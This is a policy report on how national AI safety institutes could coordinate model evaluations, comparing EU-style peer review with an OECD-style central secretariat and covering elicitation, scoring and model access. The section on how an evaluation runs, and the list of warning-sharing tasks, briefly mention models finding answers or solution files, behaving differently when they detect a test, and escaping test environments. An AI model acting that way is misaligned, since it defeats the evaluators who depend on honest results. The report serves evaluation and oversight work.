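# Peer review or a central secretariat: how national AI safety institutes can coordinate their evaluations

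## The institutes, their network and what they need to coordinate

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops ways to test them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, France, South Korea and others followed. Their names vary. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The American one dropped "safety" in 2025 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as MeriTalk noted in *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this work in the European Union. This report calls all of them "institutes".

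Nine countries and the EU work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). Governments have two familiar ways of organising such work. In deliberative peer review, members question one another's practice and revise their own methods and the common goals through argument. The best-known case is the EU's Open Method of Coordination, in which member states agree on goals, report on their own policies and review one another without binding law. In the central-secretariat model, a standing office collects written submissions from the members, compares them and drafts the common best practice. Both labels come from outside the Network. They apply to its work only by analogy, and only as far as the tasks are alike, so the tasks need describing first.

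Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work covered research, standards and cooperation, and centred on evaluations. Critics quoted in the study worried about the institutes' closeness to industry. An institute without legal powers needs the developer's permission to see a model, which could make its evaluations more lenient.

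### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what it does when someone tries to make it misbehave. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) sets out the steps for one common kind, in which software grades the answers. The Network's members wrote it as a guide for outside testers, drawing on the institutes' own work.

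Suppose an institute wants to know how good a new model is at advanced science. It first states its purpose, since comparing two models and judging a misuse risk require different tests. It then defines the "measurement construct", the specific ability it wants to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. It writes the definition in advance, lists what the definition leaves out, and separates sub-skills so that it doesn't mistake trouble reading tables for ignorance of chemistry.

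Then it picks a test set, a fixed collection of tasks, often one that somebody else has already published. Several things can rule a test set out:

- The best models may all score so high on it that it no longer separates them.
- The questions may have leaked into training data, which inflates scores.
- It may have too few items for the differences to mean much.
- It may lack a human baseline, without which nobody knows whether 10% is a good score.

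The next step is the protocol, which specifies which items to use, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. NAAIMES says that scoring should be the same for every model but that prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform badly. A tester who wants to know the best a model can do has to find the prompt that works for it. This matters for joint work because two institutes can both follow good practice and still give the same model different prompts.

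Finding that prompt is part of elicitation, the work of prompting, equipping and tuning a model so that the test shows what it can really do. The institute underrates the model if it does too little elicitation, and overrates it if it tunes on the same questions it uses for the reported results. It can avoid overrating the model by splitting the items into three sets: two to five items for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. NAAIMES counts failure to keep these sets separate among the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation, though it treats the percentages as a rule of thumb. The evaluator also records the settings, such as how much "reasoning effort" the model may use, which company hosts it, and whether its safeguards are on.

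A lot can go wrong in scoring. When answers have no single correct form, a second language model often judges them against a written rubric, and the institute checks a sample of its judgments against human ones. The method of combining results also matters. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, independently of the other attempts. An institute that averages over attempts reports 30%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds reports about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a minister comparing them would think they described different models.

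The institute runs a small trial before the full test, keeps complete logs, and has people read transcripts, because average scores can hide many problems. Models sometimes find the answers online or come across solution files left in the test environment. They may behave differently when the prompt looks like a test. The hosting company may also be serving a degraded version of the model.

The last thing to coordinate is the report. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, the members agreed that a report should describe each evaluation separately, state what elicitation the testers did, include uncertainty estimates, and explain the main findings in words a non-specialist can follow. They had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be or how much a tester should disclose.

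The guide covers the easier kinds of evaluation and leaves out tests of AI agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will focus particularly on agents in their next round of best practices.

### From Seoul to San Diego

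The idea of a network first appeared in an official text on 21 May 2024, when leaders of ten countries and the EU met at the AI Seoul Summit. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, they declared an ambition to build "an international network among key partners". When the US government named the founding members that September, it left out Germany and Italy, which had signed the statement, and included Kenya, which had not, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS.

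The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They first met in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, and the American institute chaired the meeting. A fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce lists four priorities: research, best practice in testing, common approaches to questions such as how to interpret tests, and inclusion and information sharing. The members also had a small joint test to discuss. They still had to work out the network's governance, its structure and how often to meet.

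In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped the old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a return to the science of measurement. It describes a coordinator that will help shape the work, but gives Britain no authority over the other nine members. The membership has stayed the same throughout. The Network's first best-practice document followed in July 2026, when the members met again in Seoul.

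### Ten unequal members

CSIS expected the Network to save members money by avoiding duplicate research, and to spare developers from having to prove a model "safe" by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. Both benefits depend on the institutes being able to do roughly the same work, but their abilities differed widely at the start. The sums below come mostly from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which compared the institutes in 2024.

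| Member | Where the institute sat | Money reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | New body in the science and technology ministry | £100 million |
| US | New body in the federal standards agency, NIST | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| EU | AI Office, in a Commission department | €46.5 million to set up |
| Canada | New institute | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore | Existing Digital Trust Centre, given a new role | S$50 million to set up, from 2022 |
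| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear |
| France | Two existing research and testing bodies | Unclear |

The comparison left out Australia and South Korea because they had announced too little detail. It also left out Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul statement. Staff numbers were also uneven. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people at the American institute in 2024 and dozens of researchers at the British one. These figures are old. More recently, the Greek outlet reporter.gr put the British institute's yearly budget at about £66 million in *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*.

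The EU's AI Office is the only institute that enforces a law, the AI Act, which covers advanced models among other things. The others do research and give advice. The Centre for Future Generations doubted that one body could do both enforcement and advisory research well, since developers may be wary of confiding in their regulator. It also noted that the Office still had no head for its safety unit more than 100 days after the Office's launch.

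The EU is the member with a law behind it, but in 2026 it did not have the best insight into new models. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because of its hacking ability, the British institute, which has no legal power to demand anything, tested it and published an assessment. European authorities had almost no insight into the model, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A month later the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still could not say whether it would get access, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not represent the EU in the Network, got access to a successor, Mythos 5, but not to the newest version, Mythos 5.1, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic gives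 EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

Britain's advantage also proved fragile. The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but its director told a parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to nobody outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. It withdrew the request in October. In an interview carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the British AI minister was asked how long the restored access would last. He or she said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

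So an institute's access to models depends on its relationships with a few American companies and, increasingly, on the consent of the American government. A procedure for coordinating the institutes has to work even when only some of them have tested a given model.

### Four tasks

"Coordinating evaluations" covers several jobs that are easily confused. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the Network to choose urgent work that suits the institutes and benefits from being done jointly, such as reaching a consensus on some safety practices. The Seoul signatories had a longer list, most of which falls into four tasks.

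The first task is to agree on methods: what counts as proper elicitation, when a model may act as a judge, and what a report must contain. This work is mostly debate and drafting, and it can take months without doing much harm.

Institutes that have signed the same protocol may still get different numbers, so making their results comparable is a separate task. After the first joint test, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Institutes can find such differences only by running tests side by side.

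Third, the institutes need to spread good practice to weaker members. The Seoul text refers to "mutual strengthening" of research and testing capacities, but in practice the institutes with money and access will mainly be helping those without. Advice written for a large team may be useless to a small one. In a paper on what to prioritise when resources are limited, the French institute recommended starting with light tests and testing more deeply only where those show a signal.

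The fourth task is passing on warnings. When an institute finds a dangerous ability in a model, or learns that a model has broken out of its test environment, others may need to know within days. The Seoul signatories mentioned monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October, some 400 scientists called for an international body that would keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They presumably thought the existing channels were not enough.

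### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

The tasks also give members different incentives to misbehave. Game theorists distinguish situations in which people want to match one another's choices from those in which each person gains by not cooperating. The numbers below are invented, and only their ranking matters.

Suppose two institutes, A and B, are choosing between two test protocols. A wrote protocol 1 and B wrote protocol 2, and each would rather keep its own. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

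| | B uses protocol 1 | B uses protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses protocol 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses protocol 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the two institutes each keep their own protocol, each gets a payoff of 1, the value of a test that nobody else can compare with theirs. If both adopt protocol 1, institute B gets 2. B would have preferred protocol 2, but returning to it alone would cut its payoff to 1, so it stays with protocol 1. In a coordination problem like this, the members may disagree about which protocol to adopt, but they don't need anyone to enforce it once they have adopted it.

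Now suppose A and B each decide whether to pass on early findings about a dangerous model. Sharing raises the receiver's payoff by 3 and lowers the sender's by 2, because the sender uses staff time, loses some of the developer's trust, or gives up a head start.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it withholds, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get nothing, though both would have gained by sharing. This cooperation problem is known as the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement alone does not solve it, because each would still gain by breaking the agreement. The same problem arises when members decide how much work to contribute. Suppose building a multilingual test set takes effort worth 4, and the test set is worth 1 to each of ten members, including the builder. The Network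 gains 6 overall, but the builder loses 3.

Two institutes have more reason to share warnings if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* that they will, and that a member caught withholding gets nothing from the other from then on. Steady sharing is then worth 1/(1 − *p*) in total, against a single payoff of 3 for withholding, so sharing is the better choice once *p* is above two thirds. This depends on withholding being detected, and an institute that never hears of a warning cannot know that another institute withheld it.

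Agreeing on methods is close to a pure coordination problem. Passing on warnings is a cooperation problem, and helping weaker members is mostly one too, because stronger members use their resources for others' benefit. Producing comparable results falls in between. Everyone wants them, but carefully repeating someone else's test is tedious and expensive, so a member may prefer to let others do it.

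The quarrel over British access is an example of withholding. A senior American official said the White House made its request because the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is the head start in the second table, although the table has two institutes trading findings, while here the White House made the decision and it concerned the models themselves. The case still suggests a limit on what any procedure among institutes can do, because the people who decide whether to share may not take part in it. Press accounts credit the reversal to British lobbying and a summit with company executives, and mention no part played by the Network.

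### Who decides that a practice is good?

Both models can have a central office. Peer review also requires somebody to keep the calendar, gather the reports and write up the discussion, and under the Open Method the European Commission's staff do much of this. The Network has a coordinator that drafts documents, but that alone does not make it an example of either model.

A small dispute illustrates the difference. Suppose an institute has a test set of only 40 questions in a language for which no other test exists. If it follows the usual split and keeps a quarter of them for the final run, its reported score is based on ten questions. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so the score is almost worthless. The institute therefore decides to tune on fewer questions and keep more for the final run. The dispute is over whether this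 is a sensible adaptation or bad practice.

Under peer review, the institute explains its method to the other institutes. They question it about the risk of poor elicitation, and either it changes its method or they change the common rule. Under a central secretariat, the institute describes its method in its submission. The secretariat compares that submission with nine others and decides whether the next edition of the guide should include an exception for small test sets.

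The Network has not clearly chosen between peer review and a secretariat. Its members discuss methods in workshops, and the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have each written a paper on one of the open questions, which looks like the beginning of peer exchange. Britain, as Coordinator, leads the effort to turn these discussions into guidance, which is closer to what a secretariat does. The American institute also has an influence that fits neither model. The Network's guide builds on a draft by that institute and refers readers to the draft for detail at almost every step. NIST, the institute's parent agency, observed in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the members' early consensus reflected many of its own efforts, and said that it would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. A practice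 can become common because a well-staffed member wrote it down first. Peer review and a secretariat are both more deliberate ways to choose practices. In peer review, the members decide which practices are good after debating them, while a secretariat decides after comparing what the members sent in.

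## The case for peer review: how the Open Method of Coordination works

EU governments developed the Open Method of Coordination because they wanted to tackle unemployment together but would not give the EU control of employment policy. Their benefit systems, taxes and labour laws differed too much for one European law to suit them all, yet voters would have punished them for doing nothing.

### From Luxembourg to Lisbon

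In November 1997 the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government, met in Luxembourg for its first summit devoted entirely to jobs. The Treaty of Amsterdam had a chapter on coordinating employment policy, and the leaders decided to start coordinating before the treaty took effect. The European Council (1997) described "an innovatory method", which it had adapted from economic policy, where governments had agreed on targets and monitored one another's progress towards them.

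The resulting procedure, the European Employment Strategy, repeated every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed guidelines, and national ministers adopted them in the Council of the EU. Each government turned the guidelines into a national action plan with its own targets and deadlines, and reported each year on what it had done. The ministers reviewed the reports together and passed their findings to the European Council, which then set the direction for the next year's guidelines.

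One of the first guidelines asked governments to offer every unemployed young person a job, training or other help within six months, and every unemployed adult within twelve. Governments had up to five years to do this, and those with especially high unemployment could take longer. The leaders could not agree on many of the more ambitious targets discussed before the summit, according to Eurofound's *Employment Summit agrees limited package of measures to combat unemployment*.

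In March 2000 EU leaders met in Lisbon and gave the approach a name and a general form. They wanted the EU to become the world's most competitive "knowledge-based economy" within ten years. Maria João Rodrigues, who coordinated the summit for the Portuguese prime minister, explained the new method as a way to carry out that strategy better. In *The Open Method of Coordination as a New Governance Tool* (2001), she lists research, enterprise and education among the fields it was meant for. Agence Europe reported that the prime minister called it "a true revolution in our working methods". The leaders were more modest, writing in the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000) that "no new process is needed", and most of what they called new already existed in the employment strategy.

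Five years later, a new Commission, faced with slow progress towards the Lisbon targets, proposed replacing much of the joint review with one-to-one talks between itself and each government. Social NGOs campaigned against this with support from the European Parliament and some governments, and the leaders kept the method for social protection and inclusion.

### The four elements

Under paragraph 37 of the Lisbon conclusions, the method is meant to spread best practice and bring countries closer to the EU's main goals. The paragraph lists four elements of the method.

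The member states agree on guidelines with timetables for what they want to achieve in the short, medium and long term. The six-month promise to young people is typical. It is specific enough for anyone to check, but each country can choose whether to offer training, a subsidised job or something else.

**Indicators and policy benchmarks.** A policy benchmark is a figure or example against which governments compare their own performance. At Lisbon the leaders aimed to raise the share of people in work from 61% to as close as possible to 70% by 2010, and the share for women from 51% to more than 60%. Countries can only compare themselves if they count the same things, and they argue about what to count. In 2025 only ten member states were closing the gap to their national targets for adult learning. Several members of the committee that monitors these targets then questioned a planned change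 of survey and suggested that on-the-job training might count. They may have been right, since such training matters a lot in some countries, but counting it would also have made poor results look better. An institute that scores badly on a shared indicator would also be tempted to change what counts.

**National plans and targets.** Each country translates the common guidelines into its own measures. The Lisbon leaders recognised that countries had different starting points and asked them only to consider setting national employment targets.

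**Monitoring and peer review.** The countries check progress periodically through reviews "organised as mutual learning processes". Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, the method's best-known academic defenders, point out that officials use "peer review" for two activities. In a committee review, national officials examine one another's reports on what their governments have done. In a host-country review, one country shows the others a practice it thinks works.

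Few policy fields got all four elements. Sabel and Zeitlin surveyed the fields in *Learning from Difference* (2007) and found that only employment and general economic policy had detailed guidelines. Pensions and health care did not yet have common indicators, and in research and enterprise policy the method consisted of little more than scoreboards and exchanges of good practice. The method is therefore best judged by the employment strategy.

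### Who does what

The work now takes place inside the European Semester, the EU's yearly cycle for coordinating economic and social policy. The Commission drafts, committees of national officials negotiate and review, and ministers adopt. On the social side, the Employment Committee, which grew out of a body the Council set up in 1996, and the Social Protection Committee do most of the reviewing. Their opinion describing the 2025 cycle is part of the Council of the European Union's *Assessment of the country-specific recommendations for 2025* (2025).

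The Commission proposed that year's Joint Employment Report on 18 December 2024. The committees negotiated the text, and ministers adopted it on 10 March. The committees then reviewed education and skills on 19 March and labour-market policy on 2 and 3 April, and held eleven reviews of pensions, health care and other social policy on 10 and 11 April. On 13 May they held a joint set of reviews covering countries where the Commission saw social risks. On 4 June the Commission published its proposals for new recommendations to each country. Ministers were due to approve the employment and social parts on 19 June, and final adoption was due on 8 July.

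The committees complained strongly that the June date left them about two weeks to discuss recommendations for the whole EU. They warned that so little time for "genuine multilateral discussions" could harm both the quality of the recommendations and governments' commitment to them. The Commission cannot force its draft on the ministers, but if it finishes late, the peers may have too little time to change the draft, which is a risk for any group that relies on one office for its papers.

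Trade unions, employers and civil society organisations also give the committees their views. Outside experts have a supporting role, mostly in the host-country reviews. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research, for instance, provides facilitators and writes discussion papers on themes and countries.

### One review from start to finish

The Commission started a programme of host-country reviews in employment in 1999 and made it part of a wider Mutual Learning Programme in 2005. The Netherlands hosted a review from 26 to 28 October 2020 on "employer service delivery", the help that public employment services give to employers.

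The review began with a paper, *Towards an inclusive labour market* (Bekker 2020), which explained the Dutch employment service's ambitions to the visitors. Sonja Bekker of Tilburg University wrote it as an independent expert, so an outsider rather than the host described the practice. She finished the paper in February, eight months before the meeting. The gap was probably longer than usual because the pandemic began in between.

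In a peer review, the host country presents its practice, and experts from the Commission, the other countries and interested organisations respond. According to the European Commission's *Peer Reviews*, they can assess whether the practice is effective, contributes to EU objectives and would transfer to other countries. A country can also host a review to get advice before a major reform. An expert normally writes up the discussion in a synthesis report, but the host is not obliged to change its policy.

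The weakness of this format is that countries volunteer what they are proud of. A committee review is less comfortable for the country under review, which first reports its latest measures in response to the previous year's recommendations. Other member states and the Commission then assess those measures, and everyone agrees on written conclusions, which go to the ministers as an annex to the committees' opinion. Because the country under review has to agree too, it can presumably soften the wording. But it still has to explain why it did or did not act to colleagues from other governments who know the subject and will return the next year.

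### Experimentalist governance

Sabel and Zeitlin offer the strongest argument for working this way. They found the same pattern in EU regulation of electricity, medicines, food safety and a dozen other fields, and named it "experimentalist governance". It has four parts:

1. Member states and EU institutions jointly set broad goals and ways to measure progress.
2. National or local bodies are free to pursue the goals as they see fit.
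3. In return, they report regularly and take part in a peer review, which compares their results with those of others who used different means to the same ends.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures themselves.

The last part goes further than paragraph 37, whose list ends with peer review. In Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), the goals are provisional from the start.

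Sabel and Zeitlin begin with a problem in ordinary delegation. A government tells an agency what to do and checks whether it obeyed. That works if the government knows what to ask for. If nobody knows yet what works, the government learns only that the agency followed a rule that may be wrong. It can judge the agency better by comparing it with its peers. An agency that gets worse results than a similar agency elsewhere has to give reasons or change, even though no rule specified in advance what it should do. Sabel and Zeitlin call this "dynamic accountability".

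The same reasoning makes disagreement useful. If ten agencies approach a problem in ten ways, the group runs ten trials instead of the one it would run under a common rule. Sabel and Zeitlin describe the system as "a machine for learning from diversity". Members still have to reach a consensus when a decision is due, but they treat it as provisional and keep looking for differences that might give them reason to revise it. Reviews need formal procedures because people rarely volunteer to have their habits questioned.

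They also think public comparison weakens the authority of experts in a healthy way. When specialists criticise one another openly, no ministry can easily claim that its approach is the only technically sound one, and critics at home can point to what other countries do.

One of Sabel and Zeitlin's cases shows what can happen when an office collects information without peer review. Since the 1990s, an EU agency in Bilbao has gathered national information on safety at work. They draw on a study by the legal scholar Stijn Smismans, who found that the information was not necessarily reliable because national administrations had supplied it. The administrations' representatives wanted the final report to state their own country's position correctly and were "hardly interested" in anyone else's. Many of the agency's national contact points lacked the staff to answer its requests. Governments also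 held back bad news because they feared that the Commission would use it against them in court. Smismans recommended adding an Open Method process, with publicly debated targets and yearly evaluation. This would give members a reason to read one another's reports, but they would still fear incriminating themselves. In the Network, an institute may well be less frank about its failures when the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator, is present.

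The theory has gaps, some of which Sabel and Zeitlin admit. They described the institutions "as they were designed to be" and said that the evidence did not allow a full assessment of how well the institutions worked. Their case is for the design, which could be good even if governments carry it out badly. In a 2012 symposium on their work, Fossum called the idea a useful heuristic but questioned its relation to hierarchy and its "micro-foundations", meaning its account of why individual participants would behave as the theory requires.

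They explain why officials cooperate partly by pointing to threats. They observe that when one process carries no sanctions, another in the same field usually does, and that officials cooperate because the alternative is worse. In medicines regulation, for example, national agencies that refuse to accept one another's approvals face binding arbitration. One study they cite found that the threat of arbitration alone had been enough to make agencies cooperate. Another found that companies often withdrew their applications when a country objected, which would also explain why so few cases reached arbitration.

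### Do the institutes meet the conditions?

Sabel and Zeitlin set two conditions for experimentalist governance that they consider "quite minimal". Policymakers must recognise that they do not know how to achieve their goals, and no single actor can be in a position to impose its preferred solution without taking the others' views into account. Applying these conditions to the Network is an extrapolation, because Sabel and Zeitlin did not write about AI institutes. However, they argued in *Experimentalist Governance* (2012) that the approach suits international fields where no authority stands above the participants, and the Network works in such a field.

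The nearest existing application concerns the EU's AI Act. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the AI Office, observe that the Act's system of supervision resembles experimentalist governance. They describe a field with many metrics for properties such as bias and robustness, but no agreement on what score is good enough in a given setting. They propose a learning cycle for companies, national authorities and EU bodies, and deliberately leave testing methods open because they fear fixing standards too early. They study compliance with a binding law, so only their findings about uncertainty carry over to the Network.

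The institutes clearly meet the uncertainty condition on elicitation, because testers have to find a good prompt afresh for each new model, and with agents they also have to choose tools and budgets. There is little left to discover on other points, such as the rule against tuning on the questions behind the reported score. Ten institutes don't need to test that rule separately, and a peer review of it would only check who complies. The condition also depends on attitude, since an institute that is sure its protocol is right will come to a peer review to teach rather than learn.

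The condition that no member dominates the others roughly holds for methods but fails for access to models. No member can dictate another's methods, and even the American institute, despite its influence on the Network's guide, cannot stop the others from rejecting its ideas. But no argument among evaluators would have changed the White House's request to keep new models from the British institute. A review of elicitation can still work if it uses models that every member can obtain.

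The case for local discretion is weaker for AI testing than for employment policy. Spain and Denmark need different employment policies because their economies differ, but a model that answers chemistry questions in English is the same in Nairobi and Tokyo, and a prompt that works in one place should work in the other. The institutes differ mainly in their languages, budgets and legal mandates. But because they can test the same model, peer review is far more informative than it is for employment policy. Many things may explain a gap between two countries' employment rates, whereas two institutes that get different scores from the same model on the same questions can go through their settings one at a time until they find the cause.

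The Network has no threat in the background to push its members to agree. If they fail to agree on elicitation, each goes on as before. The lack of a threat may not matter much for agreeing on methods, which is a coordination problem, but it matters more when reviewers ask an institute to spend scarce staff time on something that mainly helps others.

### An illustration: one cycle on elicitation

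The Network has not adopted such a procedure. The following example, including its numbers, is invented. It adapts the EU's yearly cycle to ten institutes and shortens it to nine months, because AI models change faster than labour markets.

| Month | Who acts | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| January | Heads of the ten institutes | A common goal, an indicator and a deadline |
| February–March | Each institute | A short plan: present practice, own target, planned changes |
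| April | Coordinator | A comparison of the ten plans, with a list of disagreements and no ranking |
| May | Host institute and an outside expert | A paper on one practice, with prompts, settings and logs |
| June | Three peer institutes | A trial of the host's practice and written comments |
| July | One evaluator from each institute | A three-day review and agreed conclusions |
| August | Each institute | A statement of what it will change, or why it won't |
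| September | Heads of the ten institutes | A revised rule and indicator, and the next host |

In January the heads agree on a goal: when an institute reports what a model can do, no other member should be able to get much more out of the same model at the same cost. Their indicator is the elicitation gap, which is the best score any member reaches minus the institute's own score. By the end of the cycle, they want every gap to be below ten percentage points on a model that anyone can download.

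This indicator can show an institute in the lead by chance, a flaw the evaluators should catch early. Suppose all ten institutes are equally skilled, each uses its own random draw of 200 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50%. Each score then has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the luckiest institute will appear to lead by about five points. The Coordinator therefore reruns the leading method on fresh questions before it counts any institute as lagging.

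The institutes' plans in February and March can differ. An institute with a large engineering team might aim to test agents with several sets of tools, while one with five testers might promise only to improve its prompts in a single language. Both plans serve the common goal, and in April the other institutes can see whether each choice reflects a lack of money or a difference of opinion.

In this example, the host is the institute from the earlier dispute, which has only 40 questions in its language. In its paper, the institute defends tuning the prompt on ten of them and keeping 30 for the final run. The peers object that ten questions are too few to find a good prompt, so the score may be precise but too low.

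During the June trial, one of them suggests a third way. The host divides the questions into four groups of ten and gives each of four institutes, including itself, a different three groups for tuning. Each institute then scores the model on the group its staff have never seen, so every question counts once toward the final score.

| Method | Questions for tuning | Questions behind the score | Standard error at 50% |
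|---|---|---|---|
| Usual split | 30 | 10 | 16 points |
| Host's split | 10 | 30 | 9 points |
| Rotation among four institutes | 30 in each round | 40 | about 8 points |

Statisticians call this technique cross-validation. Its drawbacks here are that tuning takes four times the work and that the score measures four teams' tuning more than any one prompt. The host also has to trust three other institutes with questions that would lose their value if they leaked. A small institute could hardly use the technique alone, because people who have tuned on a question cannot forget it for the next round.

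At the July meeting the evaluators ask the Commission's three questions about both the host's method and the rotation: does it work, does it serve the common goal, and can others use it? Suppose they agree to recommend rotation for test sets of fewer than 100 questions, and to allow the host's split where an institute cannot share its questions. That would change both the old rule and the host's original defence of its exception, as Sabel and Zeitlin expect argument among peers to do. A real review could just as well end with the host and its critics repeating themselves.

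The written conclusions should also include what failed. Buscemi and colleagues draw this lesson from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. They cite a review of ten years of such schemes in finance, which found little evidence that benefits to the participating firms had improved regulation more broadly. They conclude that regulators learn from trials only if they set aims in advance, keep negative results, report in comparable forms and have a fixed route by which findings can change the rules. In the illustration, the January goal sets the aims and the September meeting provides the route.

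The August statements are modelled on EU telecoms regulation, where a national regulator that departs from a Commission recommendation on applying the common rules must explain its reasons. An institute might explain that it has no staff for rotation, or that the law forbids it to share questions. If several give the same reason, the heads have grounds in September to change the rule or lend the smaller institutes some testers. If an institute sends no statement, the Coordinator can publish a blank next to its name, which is the heaviest penalty in the cycle.

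## The case for a central secretariat that works from national submissions

In the invented peer-review cycle, the Coordinator compared the ten institutes' plans but did not say which was best. In the central-secretariat model, the secretariat's main contribution is to make that judgment. A "secretariat" can be anything from one person who books meeting rooms to a body that writes the rules, so the case for having one depends on how much it is allowed to do.

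### Three levels of authority

Suppose each of ten institutes has written two pages on how it finds a good prompt for a new model. A convening office needs organisers, but no scientists, to circulate the papers, arrange a meeting and take the minutes.

A central secretariat reads the national submissions and compares the answers. Members might learn that seven institutes hold back some test questions for the final run and three don't. The secretariat checks that everyone means the same thing by "final run", but it leaves the members to decide who is right.

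A drafting office also writes a common rule, such as "keep back at least a fifth of the questions", and explains the reasons for it. Its staff must understand evaluations well enough to defend the rule against ten groups of specialists.

The secretariat can draft the rule and still leave the decision to the members, as long as they must approve the text. Drafting would give it a lot of influence, because members will mostly argue about what is in the draft. If it could issue the rule without their approval, it would be defining best practice by itself.

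Peer review needs only an office that brings institutes together and compares their work, but the central-secretariat model needs one that also drafts text. This office designs a template, calls for submissions, checks and compares them, writes a draft, collects comments, submits the text for adoption and later revises it. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has long used a similar procedure for chemical safety tests.

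### How the OECD agrees on a test method

An OECD Test Guideline is a detailed method for testing a chemical's safety, such as whether it irritates the eyes or harms wildlife. The OECD has developed more than 160 of these methods since 1981, according to its leaflet *OECD work on Test Guidelines* (2024). Governments have a strong reason to agree on them. A 1981 decision requires participating countries to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the Test Guidelines and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, which governments monitor. A company can therefore test a chemical once instead of once per country. The OECD estimates that its whole environment, health and safety programme, which includes the Test Guidelines, saves governments and industry about €309 million a year.

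The OECD's *Guidance Document for the Development of OECD Guidelines for the Testing of Chemicals* (2009) explains the procedure, and the main stages in the 2024 leaflet are the same. Each government appoints a national coordinator. According to the OECD's *National co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines programme*, the coordinators represent their countries' regulators and meet once a year. Scientists, companies and animal-welfare groups can suggest a method, but they need a national coordinator to submit it. The European Commission and the OECD's Secretariat can submit their own proposals.

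All proposers use the same form, which the coordinators introduced in 1999 because proposals had become more numerous and more complicated. The proposer explains which regulation needs the method, how well it works, whether it would save animals or money, and who will do the work by when. More recent questions cover whether anybody owns part of the method and how laboratories in other countries would obtain it. The form is due two months before the annual meeting. The coordinators send in their assessments a month later, and the Secretariat compiles them. At the meeting, the coordinators accept the project, accept it on condition that more information follows, or decline it. They have to give reasons unless they accept it unconditionally.

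Checking a method involves much more than reading the submission form. The method has to give consistent results over time and in laboratories other than its inventor's. Laboratories test this on coded samples, so that staff don't know which chemical they have. The OECD puts the cost of optimising and validating a method at several hundred thousand euros, and ideally the developers do this work before the project enters the programme. The Secretariat helps organise these studies but does not run a laboratory of its own. An AI office that only read submissions would skip the most expensive part of the OECD's procedure.

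If nobody is sure yet which method to standardise, the coordinators can first ask for a review of the field. The review covers which tests exist, how sensitive and reproducible each one is, what national rules require, and where the gaps are. A member country normally leads this comparison step.

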